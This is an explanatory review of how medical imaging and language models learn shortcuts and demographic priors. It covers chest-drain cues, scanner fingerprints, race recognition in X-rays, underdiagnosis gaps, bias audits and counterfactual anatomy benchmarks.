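Some of the most reliable cues are signs that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air between the lung and the chest wall. The drain is usually easier to see on an X-ray than the collapsed lung.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested a network trained on the same NIH images that Zech's group used. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it had missed had no chest drain, then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's overall AUC of 0.87 concealed a gap between cases with a drain (0.94) and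 cases without one (0.77). When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there wasn't.

The gap alone does not prove that the network relied on drains. The network could also have done better on cases with drains because there were more of them and because, as the researchers expected, their labels were more accurate. Editing a drain out of an image, or into an image of a healthy chest, would be a more direct test.

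Still, the labels make a shortcut likely. They came from radiology reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images taken after treatment are labelled positive. If the lung has expanded again, the chest drain may be the clearest thing in the image that still matches the label. The study repeated its main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

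The network was weakest at detecting a pneumothorax without a drain, where a mistake would matter most. Such a case is usually untreated and can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. Zech and colleagues describe how a network that relied on drains might clear a patient in an emergency department because nobody had inserted one yet. Tests at other hospitals might not reveal the problem, since those hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with drains. This harm is plausible, but neither group followed patients to see whether it occurred.

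Similar cues occur in photographs of skin. Doctors often draw on the skin around a mole that they plan to remove, so ink suggests that a doctor found the mole suspicious. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) lists surgical skin markings among the cues that earlier studies found to cause shortcut learning. A ruler beside a mole could have the same effect if doctors measure worrying moles more often than harmless ones. Ink and rulers do carry clinical information, because a doctor's suspicion is often right. But a model that relies on them repeats the doctor's opinion instead of providing a second one, and it gives little help to someone who photographs an unmarked mole at home.

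### Beer, beans and knees

In all these examples the image also contained evidence of the disease, so it is hard to tell how much a network relied on that evidence and how much on the artifact. Researchers at Dartmouth Health avoided this problem by having networks predict something for which a knee X-ray should contain no direct evidence. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports that they trained standard networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from 4,789 patients to predict who avoided beer and who avoided refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

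The knee X-rays came from five clinical sites, and the patients had reported their own diets. If people near one site drink less beer, a network that recognises the site can use it to predict that a patient doesn't drink beer. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* lists differences in X-ray equipment and site markers as cues, and says a network could learn to predict the year of an X-ray. Removing such cues helped little, because the networks then relied on others they had previously ignored.

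Some of the predictive power may have come from the knees themselves. Knee X-rays plausibly contain information about a person's sex, age and weight, all of which may correlate with drinking beer. That would help explain the prediction, but the prediction still would not be evidence that beer changes the knee.

The study therefore shows that a network can predict a trait from medical images, well above chance, when the trait has left no mark of its own on the body. It does not show that any particular diagnostic model is wrong. The finding matters most when researchers report that a network can detect a disease or a habit in images where no doctor could. For a known disease, radiologists can at least say which features the network should be using. For a new sign, the network's accuracy may be the only evidence, and Dartmouth's networks would have met that standard too.

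### Traces that people cannot see

Clinicians can learn to look for drains and markers, but differences between scanners may be invisible to them, even when the scanners are the same model. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, found such differences among four photoacoustic imaging devices of one model. These devices send laser pulses into tissue and record the sound waves the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. One device had several broken sensors, and another had sensors that responded slightly too early. Noise and laser energy also varied from device to device.

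The researchers had calf images of 295 people from two of the devices. About half of the people had peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs. Before training any networks, the researchers corrected the images for known faults, which removed most of the visible differences. A network could still identify the device perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. Given patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it reached 0.98 with all the light wavelengths and 0.74 with only one.

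They then trained networks to detect the disease and varied how strongly it correlated with the device. They expressed the correlation as a phi coefficient, which is 0 for no correlation and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. If half of the people are ill and each device scans half of them, a phi of 0.5 in either direction means that 75% of the people scanned on one device are ill and 25% of those scanned on the other. Networks trained on such data did well when the test images had the same correlation, but their AUC fell steadily as the correlation in the test images weakened and then reversed. Bias was already evident at a phi of 0.25, where 62.5% of the people scanned on one device are ill and 37.5% of those scanned on the other. At a perfect correlation, included as an extreme case, the networks classified everyone scanned on one device the same way.

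When the researchers balanced the data so that the device did not predict the disease, the networks' error rates no longer differed notably between devices. The networks still contained information about the device, especially in their early layers. Someone who tested only whether the device could be recovered from a network would have judged the biased and balanced networks equally suspect. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, likewise found that networks' reliance on shortcuts depended on the strength of the correlation in the training data.

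The bias was probably worse because the networks could recognise the device trivially but could detect the disease with an AUC of only about 0.77. With an easier diagnosis or fainter device traces, a model might tolerate a stronger correlation between device and disease. The two devices also had different hardware versions, and identical devices might be harder to tell apart. Even a study with a single device can be biased. If a team scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, a sensor that wears out in between leaves a trace that correlates with health.

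Ordinary photographs contain comparable traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. A simple classifier could often predict from these numbers how strongly the image was compressed or what kind of camera took it.

To see whether such traces also interfered with recognising objects, the researchers labelled each test photograph by comparing it with the most similar labelled photographs. In one round, they processed the test photograph the same way as the labelled photographs of its own class and differently from the others. In the next, they did the reverse. An encoder that ignored processing would be equally accurate in both rounds, so the difference in accuracy measures how much the traces mislead it.

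They then deliberately correlated compression with class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They assigned each class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often its images received that setting. When compression was random, the trained encoder's output contained almost no trace of it. As the correlation grew, the traces became easier to recover and distorted the output more. Strong correlations lowered the encoder's accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images compressed in the same pattern. A test set from the same source as the training data would therefore have made the worse encoder look better.

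The correlation with compression also made the encoder more sensitive to camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. An encoder may therefore still use related traces after one known trace is removed from its training data, although the experiment did not test removal. Such correlations also arise without manipulation. In a large set of captioned web images, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Encoders trained on a subset with stronger correlations of this kind were again more easily misled.

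These experiments used photographs, but they are relevant to medical imaging because medical networks often start from encoders trained on photographs, as the networks from Zech's and DeGrave's groups did. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that shortcuts in a pretrained model can spread to many tasks that build on it. It is still unclear how much of an encoder's sensitivity to cameras and compression survives further training on X-rays.

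### When processing makes the test easier

Hidden processing can also distort research that involves no diagnosis. An MRI scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies rather than its pixels, and software calculates the picture from them. Scans are slow, so researchers develop methods that reconstruct a good image from fewer measurements. To test a method, they usually take complete data, delete part of it, and compare the reconstruction with the original.

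Public databases often contain finished images instead of the scanner's raw measurements. Researchers can calculate frequencies from a finished image, but these reflect any changes the processing software made. Suppose a scanner measured a grid of 256 by 256 frequencies, and the software enlarged the image by surrounding this grid with zeros to make one of 512 by 512. Three quarters of the entries in the larger grid are then these added zeros. A researcher who deletes them appears to have made the scan four times faster with no loss of quality, but still has every measurement the scanner took.

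Health Imaging's *Misuse of public imaging data is producing 'overly optimistic' results* describes a study in which Efrat Shimron's team at the University of California, Berkeley, applied two common kinds of processing to MRI data and tested three well-known reconstruction methods on the raw and processed versions. Reconstructions from processed data were up to 48% clearer and sharper. One method, compressed sensing, does not need to learn from a collection of images, so the inflated results do not depend on a learned prior. A hospital that adopted such a method would lose this advantage because it would have to run the method on raw measurements.

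## Demographic patterns in medical images and clinical text

A model can use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut, just as it can use a scanner or a chest drain. It then relies on group membership in place of evidence about the individual. Unlike a metal token on an X-ray, group membership can carry real information about disease, so it is often hard to decide how much weight to give it.

Rheumatoid arthritis is about twice as common in women as in men, so a model that writes realistic descriptions of patients with the disease should make about two-thirds of them women. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which 97% of the patients GPT-4 described were women, and gives the true share as about 66%.

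The right share of women in a model's output depends on the task. A model that must name an unknown patient's sex in one word is right most often if it always answers "female", which is correct 67% of the time. Answering "female" for a random 67% of patients and "male" for the rest would be correct only 56% of the time. A model that always guesses "female" may therefore have a sound prior, but one that states the probability as 97% does not. Nor does one that generates a varied set of patients of whom 97% are women, unless it was asked for the most typical patient each time.

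An exaggerated prior does most damage to atypical patients. Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of men and women with sore joints, and 10% of them have rheumatoid arthritis. If 66% of the cases are women, 6.8% of the men and 13.2% of the women have it. Now suppose a blood test gives a result that is 20 times more likely in someone with the disease than in someone without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes 59% for a man and 75% for a woman. With a prior in which 97% of the cases are women, the same result gives 11% for the man and 83% for the woman. The woman's diagnosis stays the same, but the disease now looks unlikely in the man. (The descriptions a model writes do not by themselves show which prior it applies when it diagnoses.)

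### Recognising race in an X-ray

Radiologists widely assume they cannot tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do it. They used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social, political and legal category rather than a biological one. AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and was 0.81 for mammograms. The networks also did well on data from other hospitals.

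The researchers then tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with only 0.65. Removing information about bone density from the images made little difference. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, and networks beat chance even on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

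Gichoya and colleagues doubted that local ways of taking X-rays explained their result, because networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location also predicted race well. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that, in two popular datasets, the technical settings for taking and processing an image influenced which race networks predicted, partly because of biases in the original clinical data. These findings are compatible, since a signal can exist within one machine's images and grow stronger when settings differ between groups. To the extent that networks use these differences in settings to predict race, they are recognising a dataset artifact.

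Other evidence suggests that the signal is partly local. According to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but they predicted race less accurately and transferred poorly between institutions. They seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between groups. *Lost in Translation* (2026) describes networks trained on three American collections of chest X-rays and applied to images from abroad. Sex and age classifiers still worked well, but the predicted racial mix differed substantially from national census figures. A census is a rough standard because hospital patients are not a random sample of a country's population.

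### Ill patients whom a model calls healthy

A network that can recognise a group does not necessarily treat it worse. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues tested for unequal treatment in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). They trained networks on three public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. They then measured how often the networks labelled an ill patient "no finding", which they call underdiagnosis. In the collection from Boston, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. For example, the rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women.

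The NIH collection was an exception, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. The estimate for the oldest patients came from very few images, and the NIH hospital admits people because researchers are studying their illness. The age gap also appears in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 percentage points in the same rate between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

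Groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. If the networks had just been less accurate for those groups, both kinds of error should have risen. The pattern fits a prior toward predicting illness less often in those groups, but such a prior may reflect a real difference in how common illness is.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 younger patients and 800 of 1,000 older patients are ill. A model misses 60 of the ill younger patients and 80 of the ill older ones, so its underdiagnosis rate is 30% for the young and 10% for the old. It also correctly reports "no finding" for 720 healthy younger patients and 140 healthy older ones. Among all patients given that result, 8% of the young and 36% of the old are ill. The model is therefore more likely to miss illness in a young patient who has it, yet its "no finding" result is much more reliable for young patients than for old ones.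 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their data for both age and sex.

Researchers dispute how much of the racial gap comes from race itself. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that the gaps tend to disappear once researchers control for age, sex and the mix of diseases. It also cites evidence that the internal features of networks trained to detect a single disease reveal about as much about race as those of a network trained only on everyday photographs, which suggests little racial shortcut learning, if any.

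Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston images with varying methods and settings, and found that the more easily a patient's demographic group could be predicted from a network's features, the larger the gap in errors between groups tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age in identifying healthy patients and 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs. This makes it more likely that the networks use demographic shortcuts, but a correlation across networks does not establish that the group information caused the errors.

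A model's ability to recognise a patient's demographic group can cause harm when its training labels are biased. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, labels taken from their reports repeat the error. Jones and Glocker simulated this by relabelling 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy before training, for eleven combinations of dataset and patient trait. Accuracy generally fell for the mislabelled group and mostly held for the other group when networks could recognise the group with an AUC of at least 0.9. Below that threshold, accuracy for the mislabelled group did not fall significantly.

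If a network can tell two groups apart, it can learn a separate rule for each, including the errors in that group's labels. Otherwise, it has to apply one rule to everyone, and the correct labels in the rest of the data largely outweigh the errors. All the traits tested on chest X-rays (age, sex and race) scored above 0.9. The researchers introduced the label errors deliberately, so the experiment shows what biased labels can do, not how biased hospital labels are.

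Acquisition settings may also contribute to missed illness. When Lotter adjusted networks' scores for the differences he had found, without using patients' demographics, the underdiagnosis gap shrank.

### Corrections at a second hospital

Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the gaps. For enlarged hearts, the share of cases the networks missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Training methods that gave more weight to groups with worse results, or that removed group information from the features, closed this gap on new images from Boston while keeping a similar AUC.

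They then tested the networks on five other collections. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but a small gap in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere. The correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was negative for five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait, and weak for three more.

A network trained on Stanford images wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at nearly the same rate when tested at Stanford. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, so the network missed illness in women 3.2 points more often than in men. The original test result was correct for Stanford but did not hold in Boston.

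Choosing the network whose features revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This supports removing group information when a model will be used at a new hospital. However, networks with more equal error rates for identifying healthy patients tended to have less equal calibration, so the same predicted probability could correspond to different actual risks in different groups.

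Removing demographic information is difficult when it is spread across the image. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. On the images from Boston, race was just as recoverable from the network's features as before. On the images from Stanford, the AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, and the network diagnosed almost as well. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.566, but the diagnostic AUC also fell, from 0.742 to 0.696.

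The same problem exists in ordinary photographs. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether annotators had perceived the person in a picture as male or female. On COCO photographs, the AUC was 0.934, and it was still 0.708 when a rectangle covered every person. A simple classifier given only each picture's average red, green and blue values reached 0.58, probably because many of the men stood on grassy sports fields and many of the women appeared close up.

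Including equal numbers of men and women would not change where each group tends to stand in the images, and the researchers got similar results on balanced data. They also examined a method that learns to hide gender in an image, and found that 76.8% of the information it removed came from the scene rather than the person. A robot trained on such images would lose part of the sports field as well as the footballer. These results show that blurring a face or balancing a dataset can guarantee little, though, as the researchers stress, they do not show that a particular model treats men and women differently.

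### From training text to clinical answers

Language models can learn demographic patterns from the words that appear near a disease's name. Cross-Care (Chen et al., 2024) compares models' associations between diseases and demographic groups with how often the two appear together in training text and with actual disease rates in the United States. The models' associations differed substantially from the actual rates, possibly in part because people tend to record what they find notable.

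Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *CLIMB*, measure such associations separately from their effect on diagnosis. For the associations, they gave models the name of a disease and recorded how likely various first names were as the next word. The names were popular in different ethnic groups and for different sexes. All the models favoured some groups over others, even for diseases that either sex can have. Some models trained further on medical text did worse than the originals, and sometimes linked diseases that only men can have more strongly to women's names.

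The researchers then changed the stated sex, ethnicity or insurance in 199 real hospital cases. The share of correct diagnoses that the models found changed consistently but only slightly. A strong association inside a model can therefore have a small effect on its diagnoses when the case notes contain plenty of other evidence. A weakness of the association test is that it treats any difference as bias unless a disease is exclusive to one sex. It would count a link between rheumatoid arthritis and women as bias, even though the disease is more common in women.

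Ahsan and colleagues looked for where OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model, encodes a patient's sex. When the model described patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients it described were women, compared with about 76% of real patients. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98% and 64%.

The researchers had the model process the sentence "The patient is Male" and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, for the word "Male" at one middle layer. They then inserted these activations at the same layer while the model processed the name of the disease. At double strength or more, this made every patient in the new descriptions male and left the rest of the text largely unchanged. Activations from the word "prostate" also worked. At the first strength tried, they changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses and secretaries. The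 model's representation of race was spread across more layers and was harder to change.

To see whether this information also affected clinical judgments, the researchers took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and replaced the words that revealed their sex. They then set the patient's sex by changing only the model's activations, and this influenced its predictions of who was at risk of depression. This is direct evidence that a model uses such information, although it comes from only one fairly small model. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so predicting a higher risk for women could be a valid use of a base rate, depending on the size of the increase.

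### Audits with and without a difference

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases that didn't mention the patient's sex and in which it should not affect the initial diagnosis. They then asked four models to label each patient "male" or "female". ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) chose "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four models labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female, and every cardiology and urology patient male.

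These results do not necessarily show an exaggerated prior. The models had to give one-word guesses, and the best guess is always the more likely sex. The researchers also compared the overall shares with an even split instead of the sex ratio of each condition. With 50 cases across 44 specialties, most specialties had only one case, which each model answered ten times. Much of the original pattern came from requiring the models to choose. When they could decline, ChatGPT always declined, and the others declined in 58% to 84% of cases.

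In another part of the study, the models listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. With randomness at a medium setting, at least one diagnosis differed in 58% to 78% of the pairs. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers did not compare repeated lists for the same sex. The lists became less alike as randomness increased, which supports that explanation.

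*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) compared models' scores on a depression questionnaire with actual averages from a large American health survey. Four inexpensive models answered the questionnaire, the PHQ-8, which is scored from 0 to 24, as people from 120 demographic groups. Each model answered 30 times for each group in each of two formats, which gave 28,800 responses.

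The simulated patients were individually plausible. Only 2.7% of those with raised scores broke a rule about which symptoms depression requires, whereas random answers would have broken one 10.4% of the time. But every group's average was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high, and 18.2% of the simulated patients reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of adults. Using the most recent survey, which found more depression, reduces the excess by about a point.

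The differences between groups went wrong in several ways. Adding Keough's figures for the excess to the survey averages gives the following comparison, in points on the questionnaire:

| Difference in average score | Survey | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Black minus White | 0.33 | −0.14 |
| Hispanic minus White | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Low income minus high income | 2.02 | 4.75 |

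The models roughly preserved the difference between women and men, lost the small racial differences, and more than doubled the difference by income. Part of that increase is justified, because the prompts also said that the low-income people were on Medicaid, and real people with both characteristics differ from the high-income group by 3.29 points. A model's demographic prior can therefore be too weak for one trait and too strong for another, and a test for stereotypes alone would miss the weak one. A third of the simulated patients also changed severity category when the same prompt ran twice.

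Such instability complicates tests that change only a patient's sex or race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites audits of emergency triage in which changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers, depending on the model. It also cites a study in which repeating the same prompts changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of the decisions. The tasks and models differed, so one range cannot be subtracted from the other, but a change of 10% could easily be noise.

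Young and Matthews measured this variation in their own audit of pain treatment, where bias is likely. Doctors in the United States treat pain less in patients from racial and ethnic minorities, and in one group of emergency patients, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. Young and Matthews gave models the same cases with patients of four races and both sexes. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others only implied them through a name, with two names for each group. They paired each answer with one about a White man, using the same case and random seed.

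The first study tested four open models on six cases, and no difference remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The second added 50 cases written by clinicians and covered 24 configurations of 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the full set. When the researchers corrected only within each model, a few differences remained significant, and these favoured Black patients.

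This is good evidence that any effect on pain ratings was small. Every difference was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and nearly all those on the clinicians' cases were within a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between men and women in the emergency patients. Differences between models were far larger than any between patients. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

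The result shows that a disparity in medical practice need not reappear in a model's answers, at least for short cases with a fixed answer format. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had shown treatment differences on the clinicians' cases, so newer training may have helped. All three audits mainly tested small or older models, and none shows how the strongest current models behave with long patient records.

### Should group membership inform a diagnosis?

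Using demographic information can make predictions more accurate. If the clinic in the arthritis example ignored sex, it would give everyone with that blood result a 69% probability of disease, when the correct figure is 59% for men and 75% for women. Yang and colleagues point out that sex directly causes differences in breast cancer risk, and argue that a model should rely on such a factor as much as its real effect warrants. Jones and Glocker prove that if a model's future patients resemble those in its training data, removing group information that the model would have used also removes information that helps it predict.

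The argument against letting a model use race or sex is that its training data may be wrong about the group, or right only for one place and time. Race can correlate with disease because of poverty or poor access to care, and Yang and colleagues note that these links vary by region and period. If doctors test women less for a disease, fewer women will have the diagnosis in their records. A model trained on those records will predict the disease less often in women, which may lead doctors to test them even less. Direct information about the cause, such as a patient's work or smoking, would usually be more useful than race. Yang and colleagues would let those who deploy the model decide whether it should use race, but deployers cannot decide this if they do not know that it does. A doctor who already allows for a patient's sex could also count it twice, as with the bedside X-ray.

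Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, found that stating a patient's demographics did not consistently make GPT-4, Claude 3 or Llama 3 more accurate or fairer. But they had sampled their data so that outcomes were about equally common in each group, which left no difference in base rates for the models to use. The models still predicted worse outcomes for African American patients. That is closer to a stereotype than to a valid prior, although the patients' notes may also have differed in ways that the sampling did not balance.

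Telling the two apart takes knowledge from outside the dataset. Jones and Glocker would also have an expert decide which causes of a group difference a model may use. For arthritis, the clinic would first need to know how common the disease is among its male and female patients, measured by a method that does not depend on which patients doctors chose to test. It could then check the model's calibration separately for each sex.

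A model can also be tested by changing only the patient's sex in a case. If the blood test works equally well in both sexes, the odds of disease should be about 2.1 times as high for the woman as for the man with the correct base rates, but would be about 40 times as high with the exaggerated prior. Auditors who treated every difference as bias would therefore reject the correct model. If they compared only the most likely diagnosis, they could pass the exaggerated model when the evidence in their test cases was strong enough. For example, after a result 1,000 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it, even the exaggerated prior gives the man an 86% chance of having the disease.

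## When the expected answer overrides what the image shows

When the evidence settles a question completely, the prior should have no effect on the answer. For example, if a cipher shifts every letter a known number of places along the alphabet, only one sentence fits the coded text. All other sentences have a likelihood of zero, so under Bayes' rule even a very strong prior cannot make them probable.

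McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that language models are more accurate when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even in tasks where this shouldn't matter. GPT-4 decoded 51% of enciphered messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. The researchers had predicted this from how the models are trained. A model that learns to predict the next word of internet text does well by favouring common sequences, and they expected it to keep favouring them in tasks where this doesn't help.

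Some of the errors were fluent sentences with little connection to the coded text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter was shifted 13 places, by far the more common version of the cipher. When the same sentence was shifted 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

GPT-4 also counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, but 17% of the time when there were 29. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, suggest this is because people write "30" more often than "29". A model that answered "30" for any list of about that length would be right about every list of 30 without counting. To find out whether a model counts, researchers need cases where the likely answer is wrong.

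### Animals with an extra leg

Researchers test vision-language models with counterfactual images, which they alter in one respect so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had. The models averaged 2.12% accuracy on these images, although they had correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images.

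The researchers made similar changes to logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. Average accuracy across all seven subjects was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers were the expected but wrong ones. On the grids, 43% of the answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. The models could not have memorised these grids, so an image itself can also create a misleading expectation.

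Some of these tasks were also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% when their time was limited. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an easier test, mostly with small numbers. Each of its 554 image pairs shows a familiar subject once as normal and once with an unusual count, such as a parrot with four legs or a car with six wheels. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, a relative drop of 46%.

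People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. These scores somewhat overstate how well a typical person would do, because each answer was the majority vote of 25 people who had passed a trial that included altered images. Still, the small difference between the two scores shows that the altered images were not much harder to read.

The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong count for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors matched the usual count. Each question offered four answers, and choosing at random among the three wrong ones would give the usual count a third of the time. The answer options do not explain the pattern, because about 74% of errors still matched the usual count when the models had to supply the number themselves. Some of the matching errors could be ordinary miscounts, since the usual count was sometimes only one away from the right count.

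Models missed removed parts more often than added ones, which are at least visible in the image. When an animal or object had lost a part, they gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when it had gained one.

### Atypical anatomy

One drawback of counterfactual images is that they show things that hardly exist. They are also hard to make, partly because image generators favour familiar versions too. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) kept only 110 of its 302 candidate counting images, although it rejected some for ambiguity or poor quality.

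Mayer and colleagues used natural exceptions from medicine in their test, AdversarialAnatomyBench. They collected 200 real images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound and photographs. Half show typical anatomy, and the other half show variants such as extra fingers, fused kidneys, or a heart that points to the right. The 34 questions, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on, need little medical knowledge.

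On average, the 25 models correctly answered 71% of questions about typical anatomy and 28% about atypical anatomy. Three medical students with little experience in radiology averaged 91.2% and 83.0%. The table gives the students' results and those of seven models. The bias rate is the share of atypical images for which the answer given would have been correct for typical anatomy. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of errors on atypical images that matched the typical answer.

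| | Typical | Atypical | Drop in points | Relative drop | Bias rate | Errors matching typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 8.2 | 9% | 11.7% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 36.0 | 45% | 49.1% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 26.3 | 39% | 48.2% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 41.0 | 51% | 50.0% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 6.9 | 16% | 41.2% | 65% |
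| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 36.9 | 53% | 44.0% | 66% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 55.1 | 68% | 69.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 18.0% | 69.0 | 79% | 76.0% | 93% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite beat GPT-5 on typical anatomy but did far worse on atypical anatomy, so a high score on typical images can come partly from a strong prior. Gemma 3 4B had the smallest drop in accuracy from typical to atypical images, mainly because it did badly on both. MedGemma, its medical version, did much better than Gemma on typical images and slightly worse on atypical ones. A low bias rate doesn't prove good vision either. Lingshu-7B, another medical model, had the lowest rate, 36.0%, but answered only 11.1% of the atypical questions correctly.

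For hands or feet with extra digits, the models answered "five" 74% of the time. For fused kidneys, including horseshoe kidneys, they reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time. The students could read most of these images, so the evidence was usually clear enough to outweigh a prior towards two kidneys, though that prior is sensible when a scan is unclear.

These results come from a small, deliberately difficult collection of single images, and the leading models tested date from 2025. They also show mistakes in perception rather than harm to patients. For 70 of the images, the researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick to make a clinical decision that depended on the anatomy, such as whether one neonatal team was enough for a delivery when the scan showed twins or triplets. Here the pattern reversed, and GPT-5 was right for 88.6% of the atypical cases and 22.9% of the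 typical ones, because it tended to choose the more cautious option. A prior toward caution had replaced the prior toward typical anatomy, and the model was still not reading the anatomy reliably.

### Larger models, warnings and longer reasoning

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models rely less on such priors. When Mayer's group tested Qwen3-VL models on atypical anatomy, the smallest (2 billion parameters) had an accuracy of 25.0% and the largest (235 billion) had 25.9%. In Alzahrani's test, larger models within a family generally did better on altered images, except in Gemma 3. The results may differ because a fused kidney is harder to make out than an extra wheel.

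Warning models that an image may be unusual helps a little. When Mayer and colleagues told eight models that an image might show rare or non-standard anatomy, accuracy on atypical images rose by 4 to 14 percentage points for seven of them and fell by 6 for the eighth, GLM-4.5V. In the counting test, a warning that some images were digitally altered raised the models' average accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. People's scores barely changed, since they were already counting what they saw.

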